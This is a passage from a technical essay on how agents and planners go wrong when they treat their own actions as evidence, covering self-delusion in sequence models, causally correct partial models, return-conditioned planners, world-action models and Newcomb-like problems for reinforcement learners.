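$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), which is how likely the expert would be to take action a if θ were true. That factor belongs in the formula when the expert acted. When the agent acted without knowing θ, its action is no sign of θ, so the factor has to go. The factor for the observation stays in both formulas because the environment produced the observation, and θ influenced it whoever acted. Ortega and colleagues therefore have the agent choose its next action from

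$$P(A_{t+1} \mid do(a_1,\dots,a_t),\, o_1,\dots,o_t)$$

with past actions as interventions and past observations as evidence.

They illustrate the difference with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose an agent that doesn't know which machine is best plays machine 3. The odds that machine 3 is the best one, compared with any other particular machine, change by these factors:

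| Result | Action treated as evidence | Action treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 3 pays out | × 18 | × 3 |
| Machine 3 pays nothing | × 2 | × 1/3 |

When the agent treats its action as evidence, one loss on machine 3 raises the probability that machine 3 is the best from 0.20 to 0.33, when it should fall to about 0.08. The agent then plays machine 3 more often, and each further play raises the probability again.

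Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each method. When the agent treated its actions as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs, and in one of these it played the same wrong machine 19 times. When it treated them as interventions, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of every run. Six runs are only an illustration, but the factors in the table explain the result. Treating actions as interventions is equivalent to Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method in which the agent draws a hypothesis from its current beliefs and acts as the expert would if that hypothesis were true.

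Text generators can make the same error. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) imagine a language model that guesses that a research paper's author is "Maxwell". People who write an author's name have usually seen the paper, so in the training text the name is good evidence of who wrote it. The model then continues from its own guess as though someone who knew the answer had written it.

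### Training a model to discount its own actions

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method called counterfactual teaching. The agent acts, and its action goes into the history. An expert who knows θ then reveals what they would have done, and the training penalises the agent for giving that action a low probability. The expert's action is not added to the history. Since the agent chose every action in the history without knowing θ, those actions carry no extra information about θ, and a model that fits such histories learns not to treat them as evidence about θ.

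The method needs an expert who can respond during training. If the demonstrations are fixed and the agent chooses an action that differs from the recorded one, the rest of the record no longer applies. Switching to another record that begins with the agent's action doesn't help, even if the data contain every possible sequence, because θ may have been different there. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called learning from demonstrations alone an open problem and said it requires assumptions about the hidden factor.

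An agent that can act in the environment can learn from its own attempts without an expert. Douglas and colleagues tested this with a simulated padlock that has 15 switches. Ten switches have the same correct setting in every game, and the correct settings of the other five change from game to game. The experts in the training data know the whole code, so whenever they flip one of those five switches, it ends up in the right position. A model trained on their games makes predictions as if its own flips were also correct. Douglas and colleagues measured the gap between the model's predicted probability that the lock would open and the true probability. Further training on the model's own games, with failures labelled as failures, reduced this measure from 1.39 to 0.18.

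The success rate rose only slightly, from 16.3% to 17.1%. The model still had no information about the five changing settings, and more accurate predictions couldn't provide it. The expert games were still useful, since a model trained only on random play succeeded 0.05% of the time.

### FuzzyBear: leaving out what the agent saw

An agent can also draw wrong conclusions from records of its own behaviour. Learning from these records is safe if the model receives everything that influenced the actions, but many world models leave some of it out to save computation. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) shows what can go wrong in a small problem called FuzzyBear.

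An agent visits a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, with equal probability. It sees which bear it is, then hugs it or runs away. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy bear, −0.5 for hugging the grizzly and 0 for running. A model learns to predict the reward from the starting state and the two actions, without representing which bear the agent meets. Rezende and colleagues call this a partial model. Such models are useful when the omitted state is an image that would take a lot of computation to predict, and MuZero, a well-known game-playing planner, uses one.

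Let s₀ be the start, s₁ the bear, a₀ and a₁ the two actions and π the policy that produced the records. The model learns

$$p(r \mid s_0,a_0,a_1)=\sum_{s_1}\frac{p(s_1 \mid s_0,a_0)\,\pi(a_1 \mid s_1)}{\sum_{s_1'}p(s_1' \mid s_0,a_0)\,\pi(a_1 \mid s_1')}\;p(r \mid s_1,a_1)$$

whereas the effect of fixing both actions in advance is

$$p(r \mid s_0,do(a_0),do(a_1))=\sum_{s_1}p(s_1 \mid s_0,a_0)\,p(r \mid s_1,a_1)$$

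If the agent already hugs teddy bears and runs from grizzlies, almost every hug in its records is with a teddy bear, so the model predicts a reward near 1 for visiting the forest and hugging. An agent committed to hugging would actually average 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25.

If the agent can also stay at home for a reward of 0.6, the planner still chooses the forest, because it estimates a reward near 1 there. But the agent can get at most 0.5 on average in the forest, even if it looks at the bear before deciding what to do next, so it should have stayed at home.

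### Giving the model the policy's information

Collecting data with a policy that ignores the bear would remove the error, but Rezende and colleagues reject this for complex environments because such a policy would take too long to reach interesting states. They instead give the model a variable z, chosen so that everything the agent has seen influences the action only through z. Engineers can find such a variable because they built the agent and can record any step of its computation.

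A simple choice for z is the intended action, the one the policy selects before an exploration rule occasionally replaces it with a random action. During training, the model learns to predict z and receives both z and the action the agent actually took. In a simulation, the model draws a value of z, the planner picks an action, and the model predicts the result. This is back-door adjustment, with z in place of severity. Without exploration, the agent would always do what it intended, and the records would contain no cases where it hugged a bear it meant to run from.

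Suppose the agent's intention suits the bear 90% of the time. It intends to hug in half of all visits, and hugging is worth 0.85 on average in those cases. In the other half, hugging is worth −0.35. The model with z therefore values a plan to hug every bear at 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × (−0.35) = 0.25, as it should. It can also value the plan of hugging only when the agent intends to, which comes to 0.425. Ignoring the effect of rare exploratory actions, the best value that each model finds for visiting the forest depends on the old policy as follows:

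| How often the intention suits the bear | Model without z | Model with z |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 90% of the time | 0.85 | 0.425 |
| Half the time | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Without z, the model becomes more overoptimistic as the agent improves. In the last row, its data include hugs only with grizzlies, so it predicts no value higher than that of running away. With z, the planner can do the opposite of what the agent intended. Rezende and colleagues calculated the values with and without z for 500 randomly generated policies and found the same pattern. The agent could always achieve the value that the model with z predicted.

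They also trained models and used them to plan:

- In FuzzyBear with the option of staying at home, a search using the model without z kept choosing the forest once it looked three or more steps ahead. The models with the correction solved the task.
- In another test, an agent learned its policy entirely inside each model. The data came from an agent that visited the forest half the time and acted correctly there 90% of the time. The model without z led to a reward below 0.6 while predicting one above it. The causal model led to the best reward and predicted it correctly.
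- In MiniPacman, a simplified version of the arcade game, the search scored visibly lower with the model without z, although all the models learned from the same policy's data.
- In a 3D maze, food appeared at random on the left or the right. For a fixed direction, the causal model generated food in about half of its simulations. The model without z generated it too often.

MuZero's search partly hides errors in its model's predictions for later actions. The value estimate for the first action is correct because the model has access to the state in which the agent takes that action. This estimate makes the search less likely to explore a bad branch. Good results from such a planner therefore don't show that its predictions for later actions are correct.

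### Intervening on policies instead of fixed sequences

The interventional formula gives the right value for a fixed sequence of actions, but a planner can still make a poor choice by comparing only fixed sequences. In the forest, "hug" is worth 0.25 and "run" is worth 0, but the best policy, which is to wait to see the bear before choosing between them, is worth 0.5. If staying at home were worth 0.4 instead of 0.6, a planner that evaluated both sequences correctly would stay at home and miss the better option.

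A planner can avoid this by intervening on the policy. Instead of setting the action to one value, it replaces the rule that turns information into actions. If ψ is the new rule and h is the model's own state, the expected reward is

$$\sum_z p(z \mid h)\sum_a \psi(a \mid h,z)\;\mathbb E[r \mid h,z,a]$$

A fixed action is the special case in which ψ does not depend on z. The choice of z limits which rules the planner can evaluate. If z is only the intended action, the model can't evaluate a rule that depends on the bear's size. Using the policy's full set of action probabilities, or the agent's whole internal state, allows more rules but makes z harder to predict. To evaluate a rule that uses information outside z, the engineer has to collect data with that rule and retrain the model. Rezende and colleagues also note that their correction covers changes in the policy but not changes in the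 environment.

### Planners that ask for a result

Some planners reverse the prediction by giving the model a desired result and having it output the action that went with that result in the data. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. It predicts an action from the history and a desired return (the total reward still to come). Rawat reports that a small network without the transformer matched it on most of a standard set of simulated movement tasks, which suggests that specifying the desired return was the important part.

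With this method, the planner chooses each action in the repair log in proportion to how often it accompanied recovery. Operators had restarted 290 of the 640 servers that recovered, so the planner restarts 45% of the time. Its recovery rate would be about 0.62, below the operators' 0.64 and well below the 0.70 from always restarting.

Hidden severity is one cause of this result. Half of all faults are severe, but only 36% of the servers that recovered had severe faults. Asking for a recovery therefore makes the model act as if the fault were probably mild, even though the request doesn't change the fault. Ortega and colleagues count this as self-delusion, since choosing the goal is one of the agent's actions.

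Luck in the outcomes would distort the planner's choices even without a hidden factor. If coin tosses had chosen the actions in the log, restarts would still succeed 70% of the time and waits 55%, so 56% of the recoveries would follow restarts. The planner would then restart only 56% of the time, although restarting is always the better choice.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) made this second problem widely known with a gambling example. One action always pays 1. Another, the gamble, pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. If both actions are equally common in the data, a third of the cases with a reward of 1 come from the gamble. A planner conditioned on a reward of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average reward is −0.17. Rawat describes the general problem as favouring actions with a good chance of a very high return over actions with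 a high average return.

Paster and colleagues prove that a planner of this kind can reliably achieve a goal only if, given the actions, knowing that someone reached the goal would not change the prediction of what the environment did. Their method, ESPER, sorts the records into groups so that the group gives no information about the environment's luck. It then asks for a high average return within a group. The best scores in their tests, where 1 is the maximum, were:

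| Task | Asking for a return | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four with a random element | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The weakness had not shown up in earlier benchmarks because their environments were nearly deterministic, so repeating actions that had once led to a high return would lead to one again. ESPER removes the effect of luck but not the effect of a hidden cause. On the repair log, it could group the records by action, and the group with the higher average return would be the records of servers on which operators waited.

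Conditioning on a desired result can lead a planner to choose poorly even when the environment has no hidden state. In a card game from Douglas and colleagues, a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Choosing three diamonds earns a reward of 1, starting with a heart earns 1 half the time, and anything else earns nothing. Among random players who win, two-thirds started with a heart, because most who started with a diamond made a mistake later. A planner trained on their games and conditioned on winning therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time, even though it would never make those later mistakes.

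Here the hidden factor is the skill of whoever plays the rest of the game, and retraining the model on its own games solves the problem. Each round of retraining on the games it wins doubles the model's odds of starting with a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1, and so on. Douglas and colleagues prove that a policy that starts with some chance of taking every action approaches an optimal one with enough retraining. When the model played first in noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83.

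### Models that predict a future and then infer the action

Many robotics researchers now build world-action models. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes the basic design as a video model that generates a possible future and a separate inverse dynamics model that infers which action would lead to it. Other designs generate the video and the action together. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes DreamZero, which builds on a pre-trained video generator and learns from many kinds of robot data.

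Imagining a future before acting looks like planning, but Yu proves that in the standard form it only reproduces the demonstrator. Let h be the history, y the future and a the action. The system draws a future from what usually followed h in the demonstrations, then draws an action from those that accompanied that future. Averaged over futures, its policy is

$$\sum_y p(y \mid h)\,p(a \mid h,y) = p(a \mid h)$$

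which is how often the demonstrator took each action after h. An ordinary imitation learner aims for the same frequencies without predicting any future.

In the repair log without severity, the system samples a recovery with probability 0.64 and then restarts the server with probability 290/640. Otherwise, it samples a failure to recover and restarts with probability 210/360. Overall, it restarts 0.29 + 0.21 = 50% of the time, as the operators did. But because it doesn't observe severity, it restarts as often for severe faults as for the others, and its recovery rate is 0.625 instead of the operators' 0.64. Yu also notes that copying a demonstrator's action frequencies may not reproduce their results if they used private information.

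The proof assumes that both systems receive the same information, learn it perfectly and sample futures as often as they naturally occur. The theorem does not cover a system that always selects the best-looking future, but such a system specifies a result, which brings the problems described above. Yu also accepts that predicting futures may help in practice. This approach can use large video collections, and inferring an action from its consequences is often easier than predicting it beforehand.

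The same model can support planning if the planner clamps the action, which means fixing a candidate action and asking what future would follow. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(y \mid h,a)=\frac{p(y \mid h)\,p(a \mid h,y)}{\sum_{y'}p(y' \mid h)\,p(a \mid h,y')}$$

The planner repeats this for each candidate and picks the one with the best predicted result. The video module can't compare the candidates on its own because it gives the same forecast for all of them. Yu shows that training can't reduce the module's average error below the mutual information between the action and the outcome when the planner sets the action. This minimum is above zero whenever the candidates lead to different outcomes.

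Clamping changes the question, but it does not turn a conditional estimate into an interventional one. For the repair log without severity, the formula gives 0.58 for restarting and 0.70 for waiting, the same misleading figures as before. The recovery rates each method would achieve are:

| Log | Imagine a future, then infer the action | Clamp each action and compare |
|---|---|---|
| Severity missing | 0.625 | 0.55 |
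| Severity recorded | 0.64 | 0.70 |

Clamping lets the planner improve on the operators when severity is recorded and available to the planner. If severity is missing, clamping does worse than imitation, because the planner acts on the misleading comparison every time. An engineer who adds a planner to an imitation system should therefore check the causal assumptions first. Some systems already offer both modes. The τ₀ world model, described in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, can generate video and action together or simulate the results of candidate actions. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) reserves the term "world model" for models that predict how the future changes under the robot's actions, which the video module alone does not do.

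### A choice that demonstrations cannot settle

Yu's regret result rests on a simple pair of environments with two actions. The demonstrator always takes action 0, which pays 1/2 in both environments. Action 1 pays 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. The demonstrations are identical, so a learner that has only these must choose action 1 with the same probability p in both. Its regret is

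$$\tfrac12(1-p)\ \text{in the first environment}, \qquad \tfrac12\,p\ \text{in the second}$$

The larger of the two regrets is at least 1/4, and it equals 1/4 when the learner chooses at random with p = 1/2. A system that copies the demonstrator has p = 0 and a worst-case regret of 1/2. After trying action 1 once, a learner knows which environment it is in, and the policy it then chooses has no regret.

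The cause here is missing support, since nobody in the data takes action 1. In another of Yu's examples, both actions are common, but the demonstrator's action copies a hidden coin. The outcome copies the action in one environment and the coin in the other, so both environments produce the same records. A learner can still safely choose action 1 in this example, because it is best in the first environment and no worse than action 0 in the second.

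### When the distinction makes no difference

Conditioning on an action and intervening on it give the same prediction if the model's inputs reveal every fact that influenced both the recorded actions and the outcome. Ortega and colleagues expect this to be true in many practical domains, because observations are often rich enough to show which task the agent faces. A robot that can see the object it has to pick up may not need to infer the target from its own movements.

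The error would not arise in FuzzyBear if the forest contained only teddy bears, because the environment would then be deterministic and the skipped state would add no information. A partial model also gives correct averages when it simulates the same policy that produced its data. Traditional control methods avoid the error because they treat an action as a value set from outside the model, not as a random variable that could carry evidence about the state.

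Observations that almost always reveal the hidden fact protect an imitator better than a planner. Suppose the boxes in the prize-or-frog problem have a label, readable by the model, that names the right box 99% of the time. An imitator opens the named box 99% of the time, as the expert did, and its predictions are nearly correct. A planner also evaluates opening the other box. The only people in the records who opened that box knew that the label was wrong, so the model predicts a prize with certainty, when the true chance is 1%. The planner therefore rates the two boxes equally. If the label were always right, the records would never show anyone opening the other box, and the model's prediction for it would be a guess.

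## When the environment predicts what the agent will do

An agent that learns from its own exploration usually avoids confounding, because everything that influenced its actions is among its own inputs. This can fail when someone else forecasts the agent's behaviour and acts on the forecast. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day. Careful driving prevents enough accidents to justify the longer journeys, so the company makes every car careful. Drivers then learn that these cars rarely take risks and start cutting in front of them. Journeys take much longer than the experiment suggested, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

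The experiment was properly randomised and correctly estimated the effect of one careful day. But it misled the company about the effect of always driving carefully, because other drivers respond to the car's policy as well as to what the car does in front of them.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case of this kind, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take either the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing.

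Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. An evidentialist expects 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000 from one-boxing and 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 101,000 from two-boxing, so she takes one box. With these prizes, she would do so whenever the predictor was right more than 50.05% of the time. Everitt and colleagues argue that problems with this structure are fairly common. Employers, for example, predict whether their staff will be trustworthy, often much better than chance. Someone who can read an AI system's source code may predict its behavior even more accurately.

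A causal theorist replies that the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so taking both boxes pays 1,000 more either way. It pays 1,001,000 instead of 1,000,000 if the box is full, and 1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty.

The second argument compares the acts within fixed states of the world. The textbook chapter *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains which states each theory allows. EDT requires states that are probabilistically independent of the act, which rules out "full" and "empty", whereas CDT requires only that the act not influence the state. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of philosophers favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing.

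### Two versions for a learner

A learner could try both acts over repeated play and compare the results, but what it finds depends on what information the predictor can access, so the comparison may not settle the matter.

Suppose the predictor's forecast matches each actual choice 90% of the time, even when the learner chooses at random. The predictor could do this if it had a copy of the learner's program and the seed of its random number generator. The learner's average returns will be about 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both, so a learner that picks the act with the higher average takes one box. Ten tries of each act would normally reveal the difference.

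Suppose instead that the predictor knows only the agent's policy, which takes one box with probability q. The predictor makes its own random draw with the same probability and fills the box if the result is "one box". The contents are then independent of what the agent does in that round.

| What the predictor forecasts | Average for one box | Average for two boxes | Where the learner ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
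| The actual choice | 900,000 | 101,000 | One box, earning 900,000 |
| The policy | 1,000,000q | 1,000,000q + 1,000 | Two boxes, earning 1,000 |

In the second row, taking two boxes yields 1,000 more on average, whatever q is. A learner that updates both averages and gradually favours the better act therefore lowers q, which reduces both averages. It ends with q near zero and an empty box. This drift can be very slow. At q = ½, the learner needs about half a million tries of each act before the standard error of the difference falls to 1,000, the size of the difference itself.

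The two versions break different assumptions. When the predictor forecasts the actual choice, the random seed affects both the choice and, through the prediction, the contents of the box. The learner does not condition on the seed, so its data have an unrecorded common cause. Recording the seed would not help, because each seed leads to only one choice and the data would contain no examples of the other choice with that seed.

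When the predictor forecasts the policy, nothing confounds the comparison of acts, and the learner correctly estimates that taking the second box adds 1,000. What fails is autonomy, the assumption that replacing the rule behind the agent's actions leaves the rest of the system intact. The average return of a policy is

$$q\,(1{,}000{,}000q) + (1-q)(1{,}000{,}000q + 1{,}000) = 999{,}000q + 1{,}000$$

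which is highest at q = 1. Every step the learner takes towards the better act makes its policy worse.

Bell and colleagues consider the policy-reading predictor more realistic for AI, because anyone who knows a program's source code can work out the probabilities of its actions, even if it acts pseudo-randomly. They point out that the other version fits into a Markov decision process, the standard reinforcement learning model, where rewards depend only on the state and the action. Such a model leaves out the predictor and treats the million as a result of taking one box.

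### Exploration that the predictor cannot foresee

An experimenter who wants to measure the causal effect of two-boxing needs to keep the assignments secret from the predictor. MacDermott and colleagues accept a randomised trial as a source of the probabilities used in causal decision theory (CDT) only if no predictor could have foreseen the assignments.

Suppose the predictor can forecast the learner's usual choice with 90% accuracy, but the learner sometimes lets a hidden coin decide. The predictor can't tell when this happens, so it fills the box as often as in any other round. If the learner departs from its usual choice only on these coin tosses, its averages are:

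| Usual choice | Average for one box | Average for two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 900,000 | 901,000 |
| Two boxes | 100,000 | 101,000 |

The secret coin removes the confounding and reveals the true effect of 1,000. But when a gradual learner acts on that effect in predictable rounds, its income falls from about 900,000 a round to about 101,000. Without the coin, the learner would have kept taking one box.

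A secret coin changes little for a learner whose predictor has access only to the policy, because that predictor has no information about individual choices beyond their probabilities. The learner can instead learn the value of one-boxing by varying its policy. It could hold q, its probability of one-boxing, at 0.9 for a thousand rounds and at 0.1 for another thousand, then compare the average returns of 900,100 and 100,900. This works only if the predictor has access to the policy currently in use.

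### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues prove how far this drift generalises. They study value-based learners, which estimate the return from each action and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. Let q_π(a | s) be the true expected return from action a in state s for an agent that follows policy π. A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it ever takes is among the best, given that the agent follows that policy:

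$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a \in \arg\max_{a'} q_\pi(a' \mid s)$$

The name comes from philosophy, where a decision is ratifiable if the chosen act still looks best to someone who has just decided on it. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is ratifiable but one-boxing is not, because an agent who has decided to one-box expects a full box and would do better by taking both.

The main theorem assumes that the learner eventually takes the action with the highest estimated value almost all the time, and that if its policy converges, its estimates become accurate for that policy. Any policy it converges to must then be strongly ratifiable in the states it keeps visiting. If some action were better than those the policy takes, the learner's estimates would eventually reflect this and it would change its policy. Several standard algorithms meet the accuracy condition if they explore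 forever, use suitable learning rates and face an environment that responds continuously to the policy. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that reads the policy, such a learner can converge only to the worst policy.

If the learner stops exploring, its estimates may be accurate only for the actions it still takes. In that case, Bell and colleagues prove only weak ratifiability, which requires that the actions the policy takes be equally good but places no condition on the others. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this requirement, including one-boxing. A learner can therefore settle on one-boxing if it stops trying both boxes before it learns that they yield 1,000 more.

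Some learners never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death has predicted which city the agent will be in tomorrow and waits there. The agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and it gets a reward of 10 if it survives. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability ½, which is also the best policy and gives an average reward of 5. A common kind of learner, called ε-greedy, never mixes evenly because it takes the action it currently rates highest, except for a small share of random exploration. If it stays in Damascus 90% of the time, the average reward is 1 for staying and 9 for fleeing, so it comes to prefer Aleppo, where the same thing happens again. Visiting each city equally often over the whole run does not help, because Death's prediction depends on the current policy. With a 90/10 split, the agent's average reward is only 1.8 a round,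 and it falls further as the agent explores less.

Softmax learners do better here because they choose actions with probabilities that vary smoothly with the estimates. Bell and colleagues ran thousands of trials of a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The learners reliably found the best policy, going to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action problem in which such learners almost surely never converge, because learning pushes the policy away whenever it comes close to the only ratifiable one.

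The theorem covers only policies that converge, so it does not show that every value-based learner ends up with an empty box in Newcomb's problem. Bell and colleagues use prizes of 10 in the opaque box and 5 in the transparent one. With these prizes, an ε-greedy learner might average each act's returns over its whole history and start out favouring one box. When it occasionally explores by taking two boxes, it gets 15, so its average for two boxes slowly climbs past 10. The learner then switches to two boxes, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and one or two returns of 5 bring the average back below 10. The learner returns to one box until exploration raises the two-box average again. Its policy never converges, yet it takes one box in nearly every round and earns close to 10. If it had started out favouring two boxes, it would probably have stayed with them.

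### Reinforcing what has worked

A learner can arrive at the choices evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends without observing what the other act would have earned. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, considers a learner that repeats whatever acts were followed by high rewards in similar problems, a rule psychologists call the law of effect. The average reward after an act approaches the expected reward given that act, and EDT recommends the act with the highest expected reward in this sense. Oesterheld calls the result trivial to prove but useful, partly because people are often surprised to hear EDT described as repeating what has worked.

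An early experiment fits this argument. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that basic, unmodified reinforcement learners came to choose the act with the highest expected utility in Newcomb's problem.

The argument is consistent with the drift towards two boxes because the two results concern different records of what the agent did. If the learner records each reward under the policy it was following, one-boxing has worked best with either kind of predictor. Recording rewards under individual acts makes two-boxing look better by 1,000 when the predictor reads the agent's policy. Bell and colleagues draw the same contrast between their own learners, which choose policies but assign values to actions, and earlier ones, which assign values to whatever the agent chooses. So the law of effect leads to evidential choice among the options under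 which the learner records its rewards, whether those are policies or acts.

What an agent learns to choose also depends on where its rewards come from. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, studies agents that maximise a score from an overseer, who may calculate it from the expected value of the chosen act. If the overseer cannot see into the opaque box, assigns a 50% chance to its being full, and uses causal decision theory, it will score taking one box at 500,000 and taking both at 501,000. A learner that reinforces high-scoring actions will then take both boxes, even if the predictor correctly predicts its choices and one-boxing would earn far more money.

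Causal theorists have a reply to the claim that one-boxing works. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. One-boxers get rich because they usually find a full box, and any of them would have had another 1,000 by taking both. The same reply applies to the learner's averages. In 1,000 rounds with an act-reading predictor and 500 choices of each kind, the record would look like this:

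| Opaque box | One-boxing rounds | Return | Two-boxing rounds | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 450 | 1,000,000 | 50 | 1,001,000 |
| Empty | 50 | 0 | 450 | 1,000 |

An agent that learns by the law of effect compares rounds in which it took one box, where the opaque box was full 90% of the time, with rounds in which it took both, where that box was full 10% of the time. The repair planner made the same kind of comparison between restarted servers and the others. Adjusting for the box's contents gives an expected payoff of 500,000 for taking one box and 501,000 for taking both.

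An evidentialist can answer that the planner's forecast from the repair log was wrong, because the operators' restarts were evidence of severity and the planner's would not be. In Newcomb's problem, however, the average of 900,000 is a correct forecast for the learner's next one-boxing round, because the predictor will treat that round like the earlier ones. A causal theorist can accept this forecast and still deny that it is a reason to take one box. More data would not end the disagreement, because both sides already expect the same results.

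### Sequences of decisions

Most planners choose several actions in a row, and each choice can be evidence about hidden facts that affect later outcomes. Everitt and colleagues find two natural ways to extend EDT to sequences and only one way to extend CDT. Let h be the history so far, a the next action, e the next observation and π the agent's plan for the rest of its life. The theories predict e with different probabilities:

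- Action-evidential: P(e | h, a), which takes the next action as evidence.
- Policy-evidential: P(e | h, a, π), which also takes the planned later actions as evidence.
- Causal: P(e | h, do(a)), which takes neither as evidence.

Under any of these decision theories, an agent values a plan by adding up the utility it predicts at each step. Everitt and colleagues require the plan to be time-consistent, so that at each later point the agent would still choose what the plan prescribes. This stops a policy-evidential agent from making rain look unlikely by planning to do something bizarre if it rains, because it would not want to carry out that plan once it was raining.

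All three theories take past actions as evidence about the hidden state, whereas the agent described by Ortega and colleagues treats its past actions as interventions. The treatments differ because the causal models differ. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, a hidden parasite may have influenced the agent's earlier actions, so those actions are evidence of it. In the prize-or-frog problem, the location of the prize did not influence which box the uninformed player chose, so the choice is not evidence of the location.

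In one extension of Newcomb's problem, the agent can first pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it two-boxes. An evidential agent declines, since it will one-box anyway. A causal agent signs if the predictor has not yet made its forecast. With the fine, two-boxing yields $1,000 less than one-boxing, so the agent will one-box, and a reliable predictor will put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. The causal agent ends up with about $700,000, compared with $1,000 if it had not signed. After the forecast, it would refuse to sign because the contract could only lose it money.

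In the other extension, the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. A causal agent is indifferent to looking, because it will take both boxes either way. Both kinds of evidential agent refuse to look. If they knew what the box contained, their choice would no longer be evidence about its contents, so they would take both boxes, and the predictor would probably have foreseen this. An evidential agent would even pay to avoid free information. Everitt and colleagues judge the theories by how much utility an agent gets by following them, and conclude that neither is the final answer, because CDT does badly in the Newcomb problems and EDT does badly in the parasite problems.

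### Choosing a policy or an act

MacDermott and colleagues add the agent's decision rule to the causal diagram as a separate variable. The rule produces the act, and the predictor's forecast also depends on the rule. CDT intervenes on the act, which cuts the link from the rule to the act and leaves the forecast as it was. One can instead intervene on the rule and choose the one that maximises

$$\mathbb E[\,U \mid do(\text{rule})\,]$$

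This intervention changes both the act and the forecast, and it favours one-boxing without using the act as evidence. MacDermott and colleagues use it to characterise functional decision theory, whose slogan is to choose how you would like all instances of your decision function to behave.

Everitt and colleagues, by contrast, prove that intervening on a whole policy gives the same next-step predictions as intervening on the next action. In their sequential model, a policy affects the world only through the actions it selects, with no arrow from the policy to the hidden state. MacDermott and colleagues include that arrow, and both results are correct for their own diagrams. Choosing a policy therefore differs causally from choosing each action in turn when something in the environment responds to the policy itself, as the other drivers do to the careful cars.

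The timing of the choice also matters. An engineer who installs a policy before the predictor reads it affects the contents of the box, so a causal theorist and an evidentialist can both recommend installing a one-boxing policy. They disagree about what the program should do if it is free to reconsider after the box has been filled or left empty.

The drawback of sticking to the policy is clearest when both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1 million in the second box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes, so their followers usually find the second one empty. A follower of functional decision theory sees the million and leaves the $1,000, because the theory evaluates the policy without conditioning on what the agent has seen. By then the extra $1,000 is certain and taking it would do no harm, so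 leaving it is hard to defend as an individual act.

One defence of choosing act by act is that its bad results are due to the agent's inability to bind itself in advance. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that disasters which befall only such agents do not count against a decision rule. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, shows that this claim has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and suggests rejecting it. Whichever view is right about people, engineers can often give software the ability to bind itself.

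When several machines run the same program, the effect of intervening on a policy depends on what the intervention changes. Suppose a planner must decide whether to cooperate with another machine that runs the same code. Under what MacDermott and colleagues call physical causality, the intervention alters the compiled program on one machine and leaves the other unchanged, so defecting gives the planner a higher reward. Under what they call logical causality, the intervention alters how the code compiles everywhere, so both machines change together and cooperating gives the higher reward. Choosing between the two is part of specifying the causal model, so observing the machines cannot settle it.

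A planner can also estimate the value of whole policies directly. Bell and colleagues mention methods that learn expected utility as a function of the policy, which in principle avoid the drift to two boxes, though they consider it uncertain how practical these methods are. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that compares a grid of candidate policies. They tested it with prizes of 10 and 1 and a predictor that reads the policy with accuracy α, where ½ is a random guess and 1 is perfect. If p is the probability of one-boxing, the predictor fills the box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), and the expected reward is

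$$10\,[\,p(2\alpha-1) + (1-\alpha)\,] + (1-p)$$

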